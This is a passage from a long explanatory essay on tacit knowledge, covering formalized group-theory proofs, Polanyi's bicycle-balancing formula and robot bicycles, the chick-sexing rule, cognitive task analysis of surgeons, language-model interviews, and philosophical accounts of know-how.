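That is better evidence than it may sound, because if someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly and so left the real one off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But the proof would not reveal a mistake that added extra groups, because every simple group would still be on the longer list. To rule that out, somebody has to compare the definitions with what group theorists mean. A computer can help, for example by proving that a group has the right number of elements, but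 a person first has to know the right number.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that computers cannot take over this work completely. They show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop and which no single program can solve in every case. A claim about permanent limits needs this sort of support, but the result only rules out a procedure that works for every possible text. It does not show that people and machines will fail with any particular text, such as the definition of the Monster.

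A valid formal proof may also differ from the argument the original authors had in mind. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) examined an earlier AI-written proof and found that it followed the broad classical strategy, but its intermediate results did not always match those in the cited papers. None of the differences Asher investigated was a mathematical error. The agents had codified a proof of the theorem without always writing down what the earlier mathematicians knew.

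### Whether a checked proof conveys understanding

Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Hales cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability", which formal proofs directly support. The geometer William Thurston thought, roughly, that mathematics relies on a formal game with symbols, but that people play it only because they find meaning in it. By that standard, a proof that nobody understands lacks much of what makes mathematics worth doing. Gorenstein had a similar worry about the original articles, and warned in 1983 that without a coherent account of the whole, the proof might become "lost to the living world of mathematics", even though libraries would still hold the articles.

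The formal version preserves some of the knowledge that was at risk. Axiom published an interactive map showing which earlier results each theorem depends on, so readers can recover some of the connections that only the specialists had known. But the map doesn't explain why anyone would have tried that approach, or which of the proof's two million declarations contain the important ideas. Reading all the code is impractical. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was less than a third as long as this one, his computer ran out of memory.

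Habgood-Coote and Tanswell had already distinguished the unwritten theorems from the know-how and understanding involved in the proof. Mathematicians could preserve the theorems by writing them down, but they could not preserve the know-how and understanding in print alone. If the know-how disappeared, people could still know that the theorem was true, but they would no longer understand its proof. A clear written account could help later mathematicians regain that understanding, although they would still have to learn to use the techniques themselves.

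## Riding a bicycle

Most cyclists could not fill one page on how they keep their balance, whereas the group theorists published 15,000 pages, even if they could not put all their know-how into print. Cycling is Polanyi's best-known example of a bodily skill. He wrote that a cyclist may have no idea how they stay upright, or "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea of it", and still ride perfectly well. But Collins points out that Polanyi himself gave a rule for balancing three pages later.

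### Polanyi's formula

According to the rule, a cyclist who starts to tip to one side must steer in a curve towards that side. The radius of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance, or r ∼ v²/α.

The physics behind this is fairly simple. When a bicycle leans, gravity pulls it further over. Riding in a curve towards the lean tends to tip it back the other way, much as passengers lurch outwards when a car turns. The two effects cancel when

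tan(α) = v² / (g · r)

where α is the angle of lean from the vertical, v is the speed, r is the radius of the curve and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 m/s². For small angles, tan(α) is nearly proportional to α, which gives Polanyi's version.

A rider travelling at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and leaning by 5 degrees, whose tangent is about 0.0875, follows a curve with a radius of 25 / (9.81 × 0.0875), or about 29 metres. At 2.5 m/s and the same lean, v² falls from 25 to 6.25 and the radius to about 7 metres, so halving the speed makes the curve four times as tight. If the axles are 1.1 metres apart, the rider has to turn the front wheel by roughly 2 degrees at the higher speed and 9 degrees at the lower speed, ignoring the slant of the fork.

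To use the formula, a rider would have to measure the speed and the lean, do the calculation and turn the handlebars by the right few degrees. There is no time to do this, because with the weight of the rider and bicycle centred about a metre above the ground, a lean of 5 degrees will double in less than half a second unless the rider steers.

Even a rider who could calculate instantly would need to know more than the formula, which gives only the curve that stops the lean from growing. To come upright, the rider has to steer more tightly than that and then ease off as the bicycle straightens. The formula does not cover how quickly to do either. Someone who has memorised it could answer a quiz question but would still have to learn to ride by practising. Some advice does help learners practise, such as to look well ahead rather than at the ground. Collins calls this a coaching rule, and it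 doesn't tell them how to balance.

In *Tacit knowledge: unpacking the motor skills metaphor*, Gourlay (2005) argues that Polanyi was completely wrong about how cyclists balance. He relies on a 1988 study by Doyle, who looked at the marks wet tyres leave on a dry surface. The marks show that at the start of a turn the front wheel briefly turns the opposite way, which engineers call counter-steering. Most riders believe they start a turn by steering in the direction they want to go.

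Counter-steering is compatible with Polanyi's formula, which applies to a bicycle that is already leaning and leaves out how the rider begins a turn. A rider who wants to turn right briefly steers left, which tips the bicycle to the right, and then steers right into the lean, as Polanyi described. Gourlay has a stronger case when he doubts that riders follow the rule at all, since a formula can describe a balanced turn correctly without being stored in the rider's brain.

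Gourlay found that researchers who study movement disagreed about whether people store anything like a rule. Some thought that the brain holds general programs for movements, while others thought that coordination arises from the physical properties of the body and its surroundings, with no central controller. The second group could point to experienced athletes, whose run-ups to a jump vary considerably between attempts, although a stored program should make them much alike. But this group had no clear theory of learning, and race walkers do learn to keep walking at speeds where they would otherwise automatically start to run. If the second group is right about cycling, Polanyi's rule is a fact about bicycles rather than a rule that riders were using without knowing it.

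### A limit in the body

Collins classes balancing on a bicycle as somatic tacit knowledge, the middle of his three grades. He argues that cyclists can't ride by following explicit instructions because their brains and reactions are too slow, not because of anything about the knowledge itself.

Collins supports this with a thought experiment he calls cycling on the Moon, although his 2010 book sets it on a small asteroid with almost no gravity. Everything there would happen so slowly that a rider who began to tip could look up the correct steering angle in a booklet. He compares this to assembling flat-pack furniture.

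The asteroid is a better choice than the Moon. Gravity on the Moon is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, so a fall takes only about two and a half times as long. A lean that doubles in less than half a second on Earth would take about a second to double on the Moon, which is still too fast for a rider to follow instructions in a booklet. On an asteroid with a millionth of Earth's gravity, it would take about seven minutes.

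The thought experiment makes it plausible that a person could balance by following instructions, given enough time. But a person who learned this way would not have an ordinary cyclist's skill, and would presumably fall off if they tried to ride on Earth.

Collins makes a similar argument about typing. He is a touch typist, but when he tried to write down the keyboard layout without looking, he had no idea where the letters were. Skilled typists also slow down when they attend to the rules they first learned. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's account of skill centers on this change from following explicit rules to acting without them. Collins replies that the change is a fact about people rather than about typing, since a machine could scan a clearly printed page and type it out by rule as fast as any human. He adds that cycling does not fit Dreyfus's early stages anyway, because learners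 begin by falling off rather than by following rules for balancing.

In these cases people are too slow to use instructions that a faster machine could follow. Collins also describes somatic knowledge that depends on what bodies are made of, and compares it to sorting stones with a sieve. Using a sieve is much easier than calculating which irregular stones will fall through it. The calculation has to account for the stones' shapes, the friction between them, and how long and how hard somebody shakes the sieve. Similarly, engineers might understand how a tendon controls a limb and still be unable to use other materials to build a machine that does the same job.

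Collins considers both obstacles practical, so he counts somatic knowledge as explicable in principle. For some skills this is a prediction. He notes that nobody has given the rules for balancing on a unicycle, but he sees every reason to think they exist. He does not extend the claim to riding in traffic, which he classes as collective tacit knowledge because it requires social judgement.

### Four ways to make something explicit

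Collins can call balancing both tacit and explicable because he distinguishes four ways of making something explicit. He defines them using "strings", his word for physical objects that carry patterns, such as ink on paper or sound waves.

| Way of making something explicit | What it involves | Does it work for balancing on a bicycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | Giving a longer message when a short one is not enough | Not for human riders on Earth, though it might on the asteroid |
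| Transformation | Changing the physical form of a message so that it has more effect or is easier to interpret | No, because a clearer copy of the instructions does not give anyone the skill |
| Mechanization | Turning a message into a machine that mimics what people do | Yes, if someone builds a robot that balances |
| Explanation | Describing causes and effects scientifically | Yes, Polanyi's formula is part of such an explanation |

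The first two ways would help a person learn from a message, but neither works here. Collins accepts that no amount of rewriting will pass on the ability to ride, because learning changes the rider's brain, nerves and muscles. He compares this to how training changes a weightlifter's body. The last two ways do work, but explaining balancing or building a robot that does it doesn't by itself enable anyone else to ride.

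### Whether a robot can change what a cyclist knows

In a magazine article, Collins wrote that a robot with much faster reactions than ours might ride by Polanyi's formula, and concluded that this aspect of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton finds this puzzling. If engineers built such a robot, a cyclist who never heard about it would ride exactly as she did before and be no better able to explain how. Yet on Collins's account her knowledge would have become less tacit, which Thornton calls "action at a distance".

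Thornton thinks that Collins has confused knowing how to do a task with the task itself. A skilled typist, a beginner who looks for each key and a robot can all type the same page. We would naturally say that the typist has tacit knowledge of where the keys are, that the beginner's knowledge is explicit and that the robot has none. Collins overlooks these differences because he concentrates on the process of typing, which all three share. Thornton traces the problem to Collins's notion of strings. Almost any physical object can count as a string, and almost any physical process can count as transforming one. If transforming strings makes things explicit, it is hard to see what could remain tacit.

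Collins suggests an answer in his response to Lowney and Henry, although he was not replying to Thornton. He says that he is interested in knowledge as "stuff" that passes from one person to another, and that human experience is a poor guide to it because that experience depends on the bodies we happen to have. He counts building a machine as a way of making something explicit because nobody would build one unless they could interpret and use it. He also says that knowledge is still tacit while it is tacit, with all that this implies about how people can pass it on. So he could agree that nothing has changed for the cyclist in Leeds. The robot would show only that her difficulty in using instructions came from her own limits and not from the task.

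Collins believes that only humans know anything, which is hard to reconcile with his wish to study knowledge apart from human experience. He admits that something here is "not quite squared-away".

Thornton seems to be right about the cyclist. Henry, who otherwise admires Collins's book, also thinks that whether knowledge is tacit depends on how it functions for the people who rely on it, not on its content. A robot that can ride a bicycle also may not ride it the way people do. Turner (2014), in *Introduction*, takes Collins himself to hold that when a machine can replace a person in some task, the same causes need not be at work in both.

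But Collins's question is still important, particularly to anyone who wants a machine to do the task. They need to know whether anyone can state a method that works, and it may not matter whether skilled people can describe their own. A skilled person's inability to state something doesn't mean that nobody can state it. Few cyclists can state the physics of a balanced turn or a method for staying upright, but some people can. An engineer who cannot ride might still write a program that balances a bicycle. How human riders balance is a separate question, which the movement researchers had not settled.

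### A robot that learned to steer

Engineers have built bicycle robots by writing the balancing rules themselves and by having a computer learn to balance through trial and error. *CycleRL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. The robot in the study is a 25-kilogram bicycle that balances by steering alone, without the heavy spinning wheel that some designs use. A neural network reads the robot's sensors and issues commands 50 times a second.

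The network learned in a simulator that ran 16,384 environments in parallel. Liu and colleagues scored its riding with a formula rather than telling it how to steer. At each step, the formula added points for staying up and for keeping close to the requested speed and heading, and subtracted points for large or jerky commands. A run ended early if the bicycle leaned by more than 45 degrees. The researchers also varied the bicycle's weight, tyre grip and sensor noise so that the network would not depend on one set of conditions.

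In simulation, the trained network kept the bicycle upright in 99.9% of trials, while the simplest hand-designed controller succeeded in 76.5%. That controller turns the handlebars according to how far the bicycle is off balance and how fast that is changing, using two main numbers that an engineer can read and adjust. A second controller, which calculates its response from simplified equations of motion, succeeded in 93.24% of trials, and a more advanced one in 96.43%. The comparison may exaggerate the network's advantage, because Liu and colleagues tested the hand-designed controllers at 2 m/s and the network at 2 to 3 m/s, and bicycles are particularly unstable at low speeds.

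On the real bicycle the network succeeded in 95% of trials, and its longest ride lasted over half an hour. The simpler controllers could not balance the real bicycle at all, but Liu and colleagues had tuned them only in simulation. The result therefore shows that the network transferred better to a real bicycle, but leaves open whether readable rules can balance one.

An engineer can read the simplest controller as a set of rules, but nobody can read the network's method that way. Its designers could print out every number in it, but a reader could not tell from the numbers when to steer or why. They can still copy the network. Collins noted in 2010 that a neural network's contents can be moved to another computer without loss, which is impossible with a person's skill. Liu and colleagues put the same network on a scooter, and it balanced that too. In Collins's terms, they had mechanized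 balancing without explaining it, whereas Polanyi had offered only a partial explanation.

A neural network can be easier to read than this. Matthew Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, used a network of just two artificial neurons to ride a simulated bicycle. According to Pasadena Now, he found that a simple linear combination of the inputs was "surprisingly competent". Such a rule multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results, so it is short enough to write on a postcard.

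Liu and colleagues' points formula is a formal objective, since a program can compute the score for any ride. They could write it without knowing how to balance a bicycle, because it is much easier to define falling over than to explain how to avoid it. So people who cannot state how to do something may still be able to state the goal, though they have to include everything they want. When Liu and colleagues removed the points for following the requested heading, the bicycle stayed up almost as often, but its average heading error rose from 1.15 to 6.3 degrees.

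Some goals are harder to write down. Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot bicycle to jump onto tables a metre high, ride on its back wheel and turn somersaults. Its controller is partly readable, because they wrote the rules for switching between stunts by hand, but the robot performs each stunt with a learned network. For the table jumps, they could mostly reward the robot for reaching a point on the far side of an obstacle, and it learned on its own to jump. They considered it impractical to define a somersault directly in a formula, so they gave the training program an example of the movement and rewarded the robot for matching it closely. The program could still calculate a score, but much of the goal came from the example.

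## Sexing chicks and describing surgery

Engineers can work out how a bicycle balances without asking a cyclist, because they have a theory of how bodies move. Many other skills have no such theory, so anyone who wants to describe one of these skills has to start with the people who have it, and they often say they just see the answer.

Chick sexers, a well-known example, separate newly hatched male and female chickens at about 1,000 an hour. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that they often claim to have no idea how they decide. One told a colleague, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

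### A man who had sexed 55 million chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks, which eat expensive feed and never lay, as early as possible. But a cockerel's comb appears only about a month after hatching, and for thousands of years farmers had no reliable way to tell males from females before then. In the late 1920s people in Japan found a small visible difference between the sexes. A Japanese delegation demonstrated the method in Canada in 1934, and schools for chick sexers opened in Washington State and California the same year.

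The sexer holds the chick in one hand, squeezes out its droppings and gently opens the vent to expose a swelling about the size of a pinhead, called the bead. The bead differs between males and females, but few people can see how without help. The psychologist Irving Biederman found a set of 18 pictures of beads in a textbook and returned to it from time to time for almost twenty years without working out the difference. Nearly all the other psychologists he asked also failed.

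According to a 1984 newspaper article, Heimer Carlson had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar watched and interviewed him while he sorted several hundred chicks. He looked at each bead for about half a second. They then gave him a copy of the textbook pictures and asked him to circle the important part of each one.

Once they knew where to look, the two psychologists found the difference themselves. A male's bead bulges outwards, while a female's is flat or concave. They sketched the shapes and showed them to Carlson, who agreed that they distinguished the sexes. Carlson had articulated part of what he knew by pointing, and the psychologists then codified it as a rule. Some other sexers had come close to the rule in their own words, calling males "round" and females "pointy".

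The rule suits human eyesight because a bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle. People can also tell whether an edge curves outwards or inwards much faster and more accurately than they can judge how strongly it curves.

### A one-minute lesson

Biederman and Shiffrar tested the rule on 36 students and staff at two American universities, none of whom knew anything about chick sexing. Everyone first sorted the 18 pictures into males and females, without finding out which answers were right. The participants at one university then spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet, while those at the other received no help. Both groups then sorted the pictures again, in a different order.

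The sheet described two large lobes near the bottom of each picture and directed readers to look for a bead between their ends or just above them. A male's bead would look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon. A female's would look either flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Simple sketches showed examples of each.

The instructed novices improved from 60.5% correct to 84%. The uninstructed group fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so practice with the pictures doesn't explain the gain. Five professionals with an average of 24 years of full-time experience scored 72% on the same pictures.

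The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated how often each group got each picture right. The correlation between the two groups' scores, which would be 1 for a perfect match, rose from .21 before the lesson to .82 afterwards. This suggests that the professionals were using something like the rule, but the pictures may explain part of the match. In one picture of a female, the camera angle made a concave bead look convex, and all five professionals called it a male. A novice who followed the sheet would probably have done the same, whatever method the professionals used.

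After one minute of instruction, the novices outscored the professionals on pictures of chicks, but the professionals were still better at sexing live ones. The poultry scientist who first published the pictures had chosen them to illustrate rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar adjusted the scores for how common each type is, the professionals rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices to 89.8%. Professionals are more than 98% accurate at work, where they can squeeze a live chick and watch the bead change shape. Biederman and Shiffrar think this explains much of the remaining difference between the professionals' accuracy at work and on the pictures. The novices had never held a chick, and handling one takes a dexterity that is presumably somatic tacit knowledge.

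Hatcheries need the extra accuracy. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, someone with 89.8% accuracy would lose about $27 for every thousand chicks. The professionals said their best accuracy averaged 99.4%, which would earn them almost $8 for the same number.

The professional sexers estimated that they had reached 95% accuracy after two or three months but took two to six years to reach their peak. They spent much of that time learning unusual types of bead. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers need to recognise these types individually because the simple difference in shape isn't always visible. They suggest that an album of labelled pictures could make the learning much faster, though they did not test one. None of the professionals had seen pictures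 of the types or remembered simple diagrams from their training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work. Years of practice may therefore have been necessary partly because nobody had produced better teaching materials.

### Seeing a whole and using its parts

Horsey considers two explanations for the feeling that one simply sees a chick as male. The sexer may recognise the whole at once, without using separate features, or may use separate features without being aware of it.

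Horsey favours the second explanation, mainly because of experiments on reading. Fluent readers feel that they recognise whole words at a glance. But people who were asked whether a word on a screen named a flower often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". This suggests that they were turning the letters into sounds without noticing. Children also learn to read better when they are explicitly taught which letters make which sounds, even though they stop thinking about the letters once they are fluent.

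Many birdwatchers can similarly identify a distant bird by its general look, which they call its "jizz", without being able to say what that look consists of. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came closer, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. The birdwatchers had apparently been relying on the tail, although they thought they were responding to the whole bird.

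Polanyi emphasised how hard it is to state a clue while relying on it, whereas Horsey emphasises that a teacher can point the clues out. Horsey argues that people can learn to use a feature unconsciously, but only if something first directs their attention to it. This would explain why farmers could handle chicks all their lives without learning to sex them, and how an instruction can help someone acquire a skill they later use without thinking about the instruction.

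The evidence from reading supports this only by analogy. Letters are separate marks that all have names already. The features that make a face familiar may be harder to separate, and there may be too many to list. They may also depend on one another. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect this of the rarer types of bead, where the feature that matters in one type may not matter in another. Horsey gives good reasons to look for separate features behind an expert's judgement, but someone still has to find them in each case.

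### What surgeons leave out

Surgeons, unlike chick sexers, explain their work to trainees every day. But Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) note in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* that research in various fields suggests experts often omit critical information about their judgements and decisions.

Cognitive task analysis is a group of methods for recovering this information. Usually an interviewer goes through a task with an expert step by step and asks about the goal of each step, the choices it involves and the mistakes beginners make. Some questions are about things the expert may never have tried to describe. For example, *Understanding the Cognitive Demands, Skills, and Assessment Approaches for Endotracheal Intubation* studied how clinicians place a breathing tube and asked them what they see or feel when the blade is in the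 right position.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, compared such interviews with ordinary teaching. They filmed three surgeons with a reputation as outstanding teachers teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. After the procedure, the surgeons described it again from memory, and then an interviewer questioned them in detail. The researchers used the interviews to list 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, then checked how many of these each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

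| | Steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to skills becoming automatic with practice, so that experts have "literally lost access" to what they do. This is probably too strong, because the lists came from interviews with the same three surgeons, who between them must have been able to state every item when asked the right questions.

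Some of the omissions also have a simpler explanation. The list of essential steps includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works. Surgeons are surely still aware of these steps, but they might not think them worth mentioning during a procedure. This resembles the mismatched salience that Collins found among physicists. Other steps are more likely to have become automatic, such as judging how far one can push the instrument without causing harm. But the published list records only that the surgeon must make this judgement, so a trainee will not learn from it how far is safe.

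Sullivan and others later used a stricter comparison in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014). They filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon cuts into the front of the neck to open a blocked airway, and interviewed three other surgeons to help create a reference list for the procedure. While teaching, the experts left out an average of 51% of the actions, 73% of the decisions and 71% of the clinical knowledge on the list. They explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions.

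When the experts described the procedure in interviews without prompting, they mentioned an average of 20 of the 46 items (44%). With the interviewer's prompts, the average rose to 31 (66%), which still left out about a third of the list.

The true share may be lower, because a list drawn from interviews cannot include anything that every surgeon left out. A hatchery can settle a disagreement about a chick by cutting it open and examining its sex organs, but researchers have no comparable way to check whether a description of an operation is complete.

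### What the interviews are worth to trainees

It is easier to test whether the recovered steps are useful. For *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (2011), Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues interviewed six trauma surgeons about the cricothyrotomy and combined their answers into a script, slides and a checklist. They then randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to learn the procedure either from these materials or from the usual lecture, demonstration and practice.

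Five surgeons, who did not know which teaching each trainee had received, watched the trainees operate on a model. The 12 trainees with the new materials averaged 17.75 out of 19, against 15.14 for the other 14. The group with the new materials was also more confident, but the two groups did not differ significantly on a written test of what to do and when.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of the new materials. Campbell and colleagues based both the materials and the scoring on the same interviews, so the group taught with them had practised with something close to the marking scheme. That group's instructor was also one of the surgeons interviewed. Still, the steps that trainees performed correctly were ones that experts considered important. There is also some evidence from hip replacement. *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay*, a review for orthopaedic surgeons,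 cites a study in which such training made trainees faster and more accurate and reduced their errors.

Cognitive task analysis takes a lot of work. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that their colonoscopy study took about 30 hours, and cited a general figure of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise. More ambitious projects take far longer. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, which sets out how to build tests of surgical skill, recommends interviews that typically involve more than 15 experts and take three to six months. When the analysis takes this much work, hospitals will leave unwritten much of what their surgeons could state, for the reasons that Cowan and colleagues gave.

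### Interviews run by language models

Some researchers hope to reduce the cost by having large language models, the programs behind chatbots, conduct the interviews. Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, built a chatbot that asks customers what they need from new software. In 33 simulated interviews, it recovered up to 73.7% of the requirements and made about as many mistakes as human interviewers. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, ran 864 simulations in which a model questioned the employees of an imaginary company about the contents of a data table. The model obtained the full description 94.9% of the time.

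We can infer little about skills like surgery from these results. In Zuin and colleagues' simulations, other language models played the employees, and their knowledge was a set of facts the researchers had already written down. The interviewer only had to find the right employee and ask. That is useful for relational tacit knowledge, which is often scattered around an organisation, but no expert had to describe something they normally did without thinking.

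Roudiere and Lento (2026), in *From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents*, tried a similar system on 12 real consultants at their own company, who had to write reports on their projects. The interviews took about an hour and a half on average, compared with four or five hours to write a report by hand. A language model rated the new reports slightly above the best of the older ones, but the same model had written the new reports. The consultants found most of the questions relevant, although they sometimes had to remove things the system had made up. They were least satisfied with the section about their own tasks, and seven of the 12 locked it to make the interviewer move on.

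A model can also study what experts do instead of asking them about it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a set of 320 conversations in which a young pupil made a mistake in mathematics, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The model used these examples to write a list of steps for responding to mistakes. Cho and colleagues compared the list with a three-step guide that other researchers had produced through cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors.

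They tested the guides on 456 people who had never tutored mathematics. GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. Without a guide, the novices averaged 0.84 points less than the experts. The guide from the interviews reduced the difference to 0.43, and the guide from the conversations removed it. When GPT-4o wrote a guide without seeing any conversations, the novices did about as well as with the guide from the interviews, so the extra improvement from the conversation guide seems to have come from the experts' replies.

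Most of that improvement was in caring. The model found that experts begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, and it made each of these a separate step. The guide from the interviews listed encouragement only as one of ten possible strategies. So the expert tutors could say that they encourage pupils, but the interviews apparently didn't capture how regularly they do it, which is easier to see in a few hundred replies than to remember.

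Cho and colleagues present their findings as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. The findings support it as a claim about what experts say in interviews. But if a model can write down what the experts left out, that knowledge was only weakly tacit. The scores probably miss a good deal, since people who have read a short guide can hardly be as skilled as experienced teachers. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are far more capable, so they may recover more of the experts' knowledge.

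### Why "I just see it" is weak evidence

When an expert says "I just see it", someone may still be able to state the reasons. Carlson could circle the right spot in 18 pictures and recognise the rule when he saw a sketch of it. Biederman learned much more by giving him pictures to mark than he would have by asking him to explain himself. A long history of failing to find the reasons is also weak evidence that they can't be stated, since Biederman had puzzled over the same pictures for almost twenty years before he showed them to a chick sexer.

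Experts can also overestimate how much they can explain. The surgeons gave fluent explanations that left out more than half of the decisions, and a trainee would have had no way to tell. Anyone who uses an expert's account to write instructions, or to specify a goal for an AI agent, should therefore be as wary of an explanation that sounds complete as of a claim that no explanation is possible.

A better test is to give the written account to people who lack the skill and measure how well they do. The rule about beads partly passes this test, because it helped novices sort pictures far better than chance, though not accurately enough to keep a job at a hatchery. An album of rare types might capture some of the remaining skill, but some would probably still require practice with live birds.

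The test works well for chicks because everyone agrees on the right answer. But somebody has to judge whether a novice's briefing note is any good, and that is usually the expert who recognizes a good one intuitively.

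## Showing instead of stating

Experts who cannot write down how to do something can often show it. A craft teacher holds a chisel against the wood and tells an apprentice, "do it like this". A senior anaesthetist tilts a patient's head back and tells a trainee to stop "about here". Someone who only read these words would learn almost nothing, but the apprentice and the trainee may learn what they need.

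In *Tacit knowledge second stab*, Thornton compares two cooks making béchamel sauce. One follows a recipe, with measured ingredients and a fixed cooking time. The other works by eye, heating butter and flour until the mixture looks right, then stirring in milk a little at a time. With each addition the sauce becomes almost as thin as milk and then stiffens again, more slowly as the cooking goes on. With too much milk, it will never thicken. The cook has to notice when the stiffening has slowed enough that one last splash, together with the heat left in the sauce, will give the right thickness by the time people eat it. If a beginner asks how slow is slow enough, the cook can only point to the pan and say "that slow".

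Anaesthetists also rely on judgements of this kind. *Clinical judgement, expertise and skilled coping* (Thornton, 2010) draws on a study in which Smith, Pope and colleagues observed and interviewed anaesthetists at work. One had been a consultant for 15 years but felt "like a fish out of water" after changing working environment. In another case, two formal guidelines conflicted, and the anaesthetist had to decide which suited the circumstances. Smith and colleagues call much of this knowledge tacit and add that, by definition, nobody can ever fully articulate it. Gascoigne and Thornton reject that definition.

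### Tacit, but still knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge* (Gascoigne and Thornton, 2013) begins with the spread of written guidelines, targets and performance indicators, which reformers have used to replace implicit standards. Psychiatry has gone through a similar change. *Psychiatric diagnosis, tacit knowledge, and criteria* (Thornton, 2016) explains that the field's two main classifications define diagnoses by lists of symptoms to make diagnostic judgements more reliable. Critics reply that the lists do not capture how skilled clinicians connect symptoms with a diagnosis.

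Anyone who wants to defend the clinicians' judgement as knowledge faces the dilemma that Thornton raised about tacit knowledge in general: what nobody can convey hardly seems to be knowledge, and what people can convey hardly seems tacit. Gascoigne and Thornton set out the options as three principles:

- **Codifiability:** people can fully articulate all knowledge in terms that do not depend on context.
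- **Inarticulacy:** there can be knowledge that nobody can articulate.
- **Articulacy:** people can articulate all knowledge, either in terms that do not depend on context or in terms that do.

Gascoigne and Thornton treat tacit knowledge as knowledge that a person can articulate but not codify. If it could be codified, it would not be tacit, and if it could not be articulated, it would be hard to say what the person knows. To codify a cook's knowledge, someone would have to state it in general terms that a reader could apply in another kitchen, without the cook. The cook can articulate it just by getting it across, for example by stirring the sauce and saying "this".

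Showing works only if the cook is skilled enough to produce the right thickness and the pupil has what Gascoigne and Thornton call "eyes to see". Someone who had never watched a liquid thicken might not realise which feature of the sauce the cook meant by "this".

### Knowing how and knowing that

Much of the account comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in 1945 distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He rejected the idea that people act intelligently only when guided by a proposition, a statement that can be true or false.

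Suppose this idea were right, and the cook could make the sauce intelligently only by first considering the proposition "stop adding milk when the stiffening slows". The cook could consider a proposition unintelligently, for instance by thinking of the wrong one or applying it too early. To consider it intelligently, the cook would first have to consider a second proposition, and before that a third, and so on without end, and would never get as far as pouring the milk. Ryle concluded that people can act intelligently without consulting a proposition first.

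This argument shows that skill cannot consist entirely of consulting statements, but it leaves open whether anyone can describe what a skilled person does. Thornton therefore says that the argument gives Polanyi's famous sentence only qualified support.

In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. In their example, Hannah cannot ride a bicycle. Susan points to John, who is riding one, and says, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle." If Susan is right, Hannah now knows that John's way of riding is a way for her to ride too, but she still can't ride. Stanley and Williamson answer that someone who knows how to ride must know this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means grasping the way of riding as something to do and not just as something to watch.

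Gascoigne and Thornton accept that Susan can refer to a way of riding by pointing to it, even if she can't describe it. But they want to keep the link between knowing how to do something and being able to do it. If someone says Irina knows how to add, we expect her to be able to add.

### An unnamed shade and a frisbee

John McDowell argued that people can have a concept of something without a general description of it. Suppose someone sees a shade of blue that they have no name for. McDowell points out that they can still call it "that shade", so their knowledge of the colour does not have to go beyond their concepts, even though it seems to. The phrase is exactly as precise as their experience, provided they can recognise the shade again, at least for a short time. But it means nothing to someone who cannot see the colour, so they could not use it to order a tin of the paint by telephone.

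McDowell extended this idea to skilled action in a long dispute with Dreyfus, who held that experts at their best act without using concepts. Dreyfus's example was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who could not throw to first base if he thought about what he was doing. McDowell replied that when Knoblauch still had the skill, he was putting a concept into practice by throwing well, and that thinking did harm only when it became detached from the throw. Similarly, he argued, a person who catches a frisbee is acting on the concept of "catching this", even without time to put it into words. McDowell thinks that a dog catching the same frisbee has no such concept.

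Thornton argues that Dreyfus wrongly assumed that concepts must be independent of any situation. A thought about "that cat" depends on a particular cat, but it still has content, and other people in the room can understand it. A skill can likewise depend on a particular piano or patient and still involve concepts.

On McDowell's view, an anaesthetist's feel for a patient involves the same concepts as what the anaesthetist says about a guideline. This makes it easier to understand how each could influence the other, which would be hard to explain if Dreyfus were right. Thornton (2012) thinks this continuity between practical know-how and judgements in words has implications for teaching. For example, a trainee who has just watched a demonstration can sensibly ask "why there?" and expect a reason.

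### How to continue 2, 4, 6, 8

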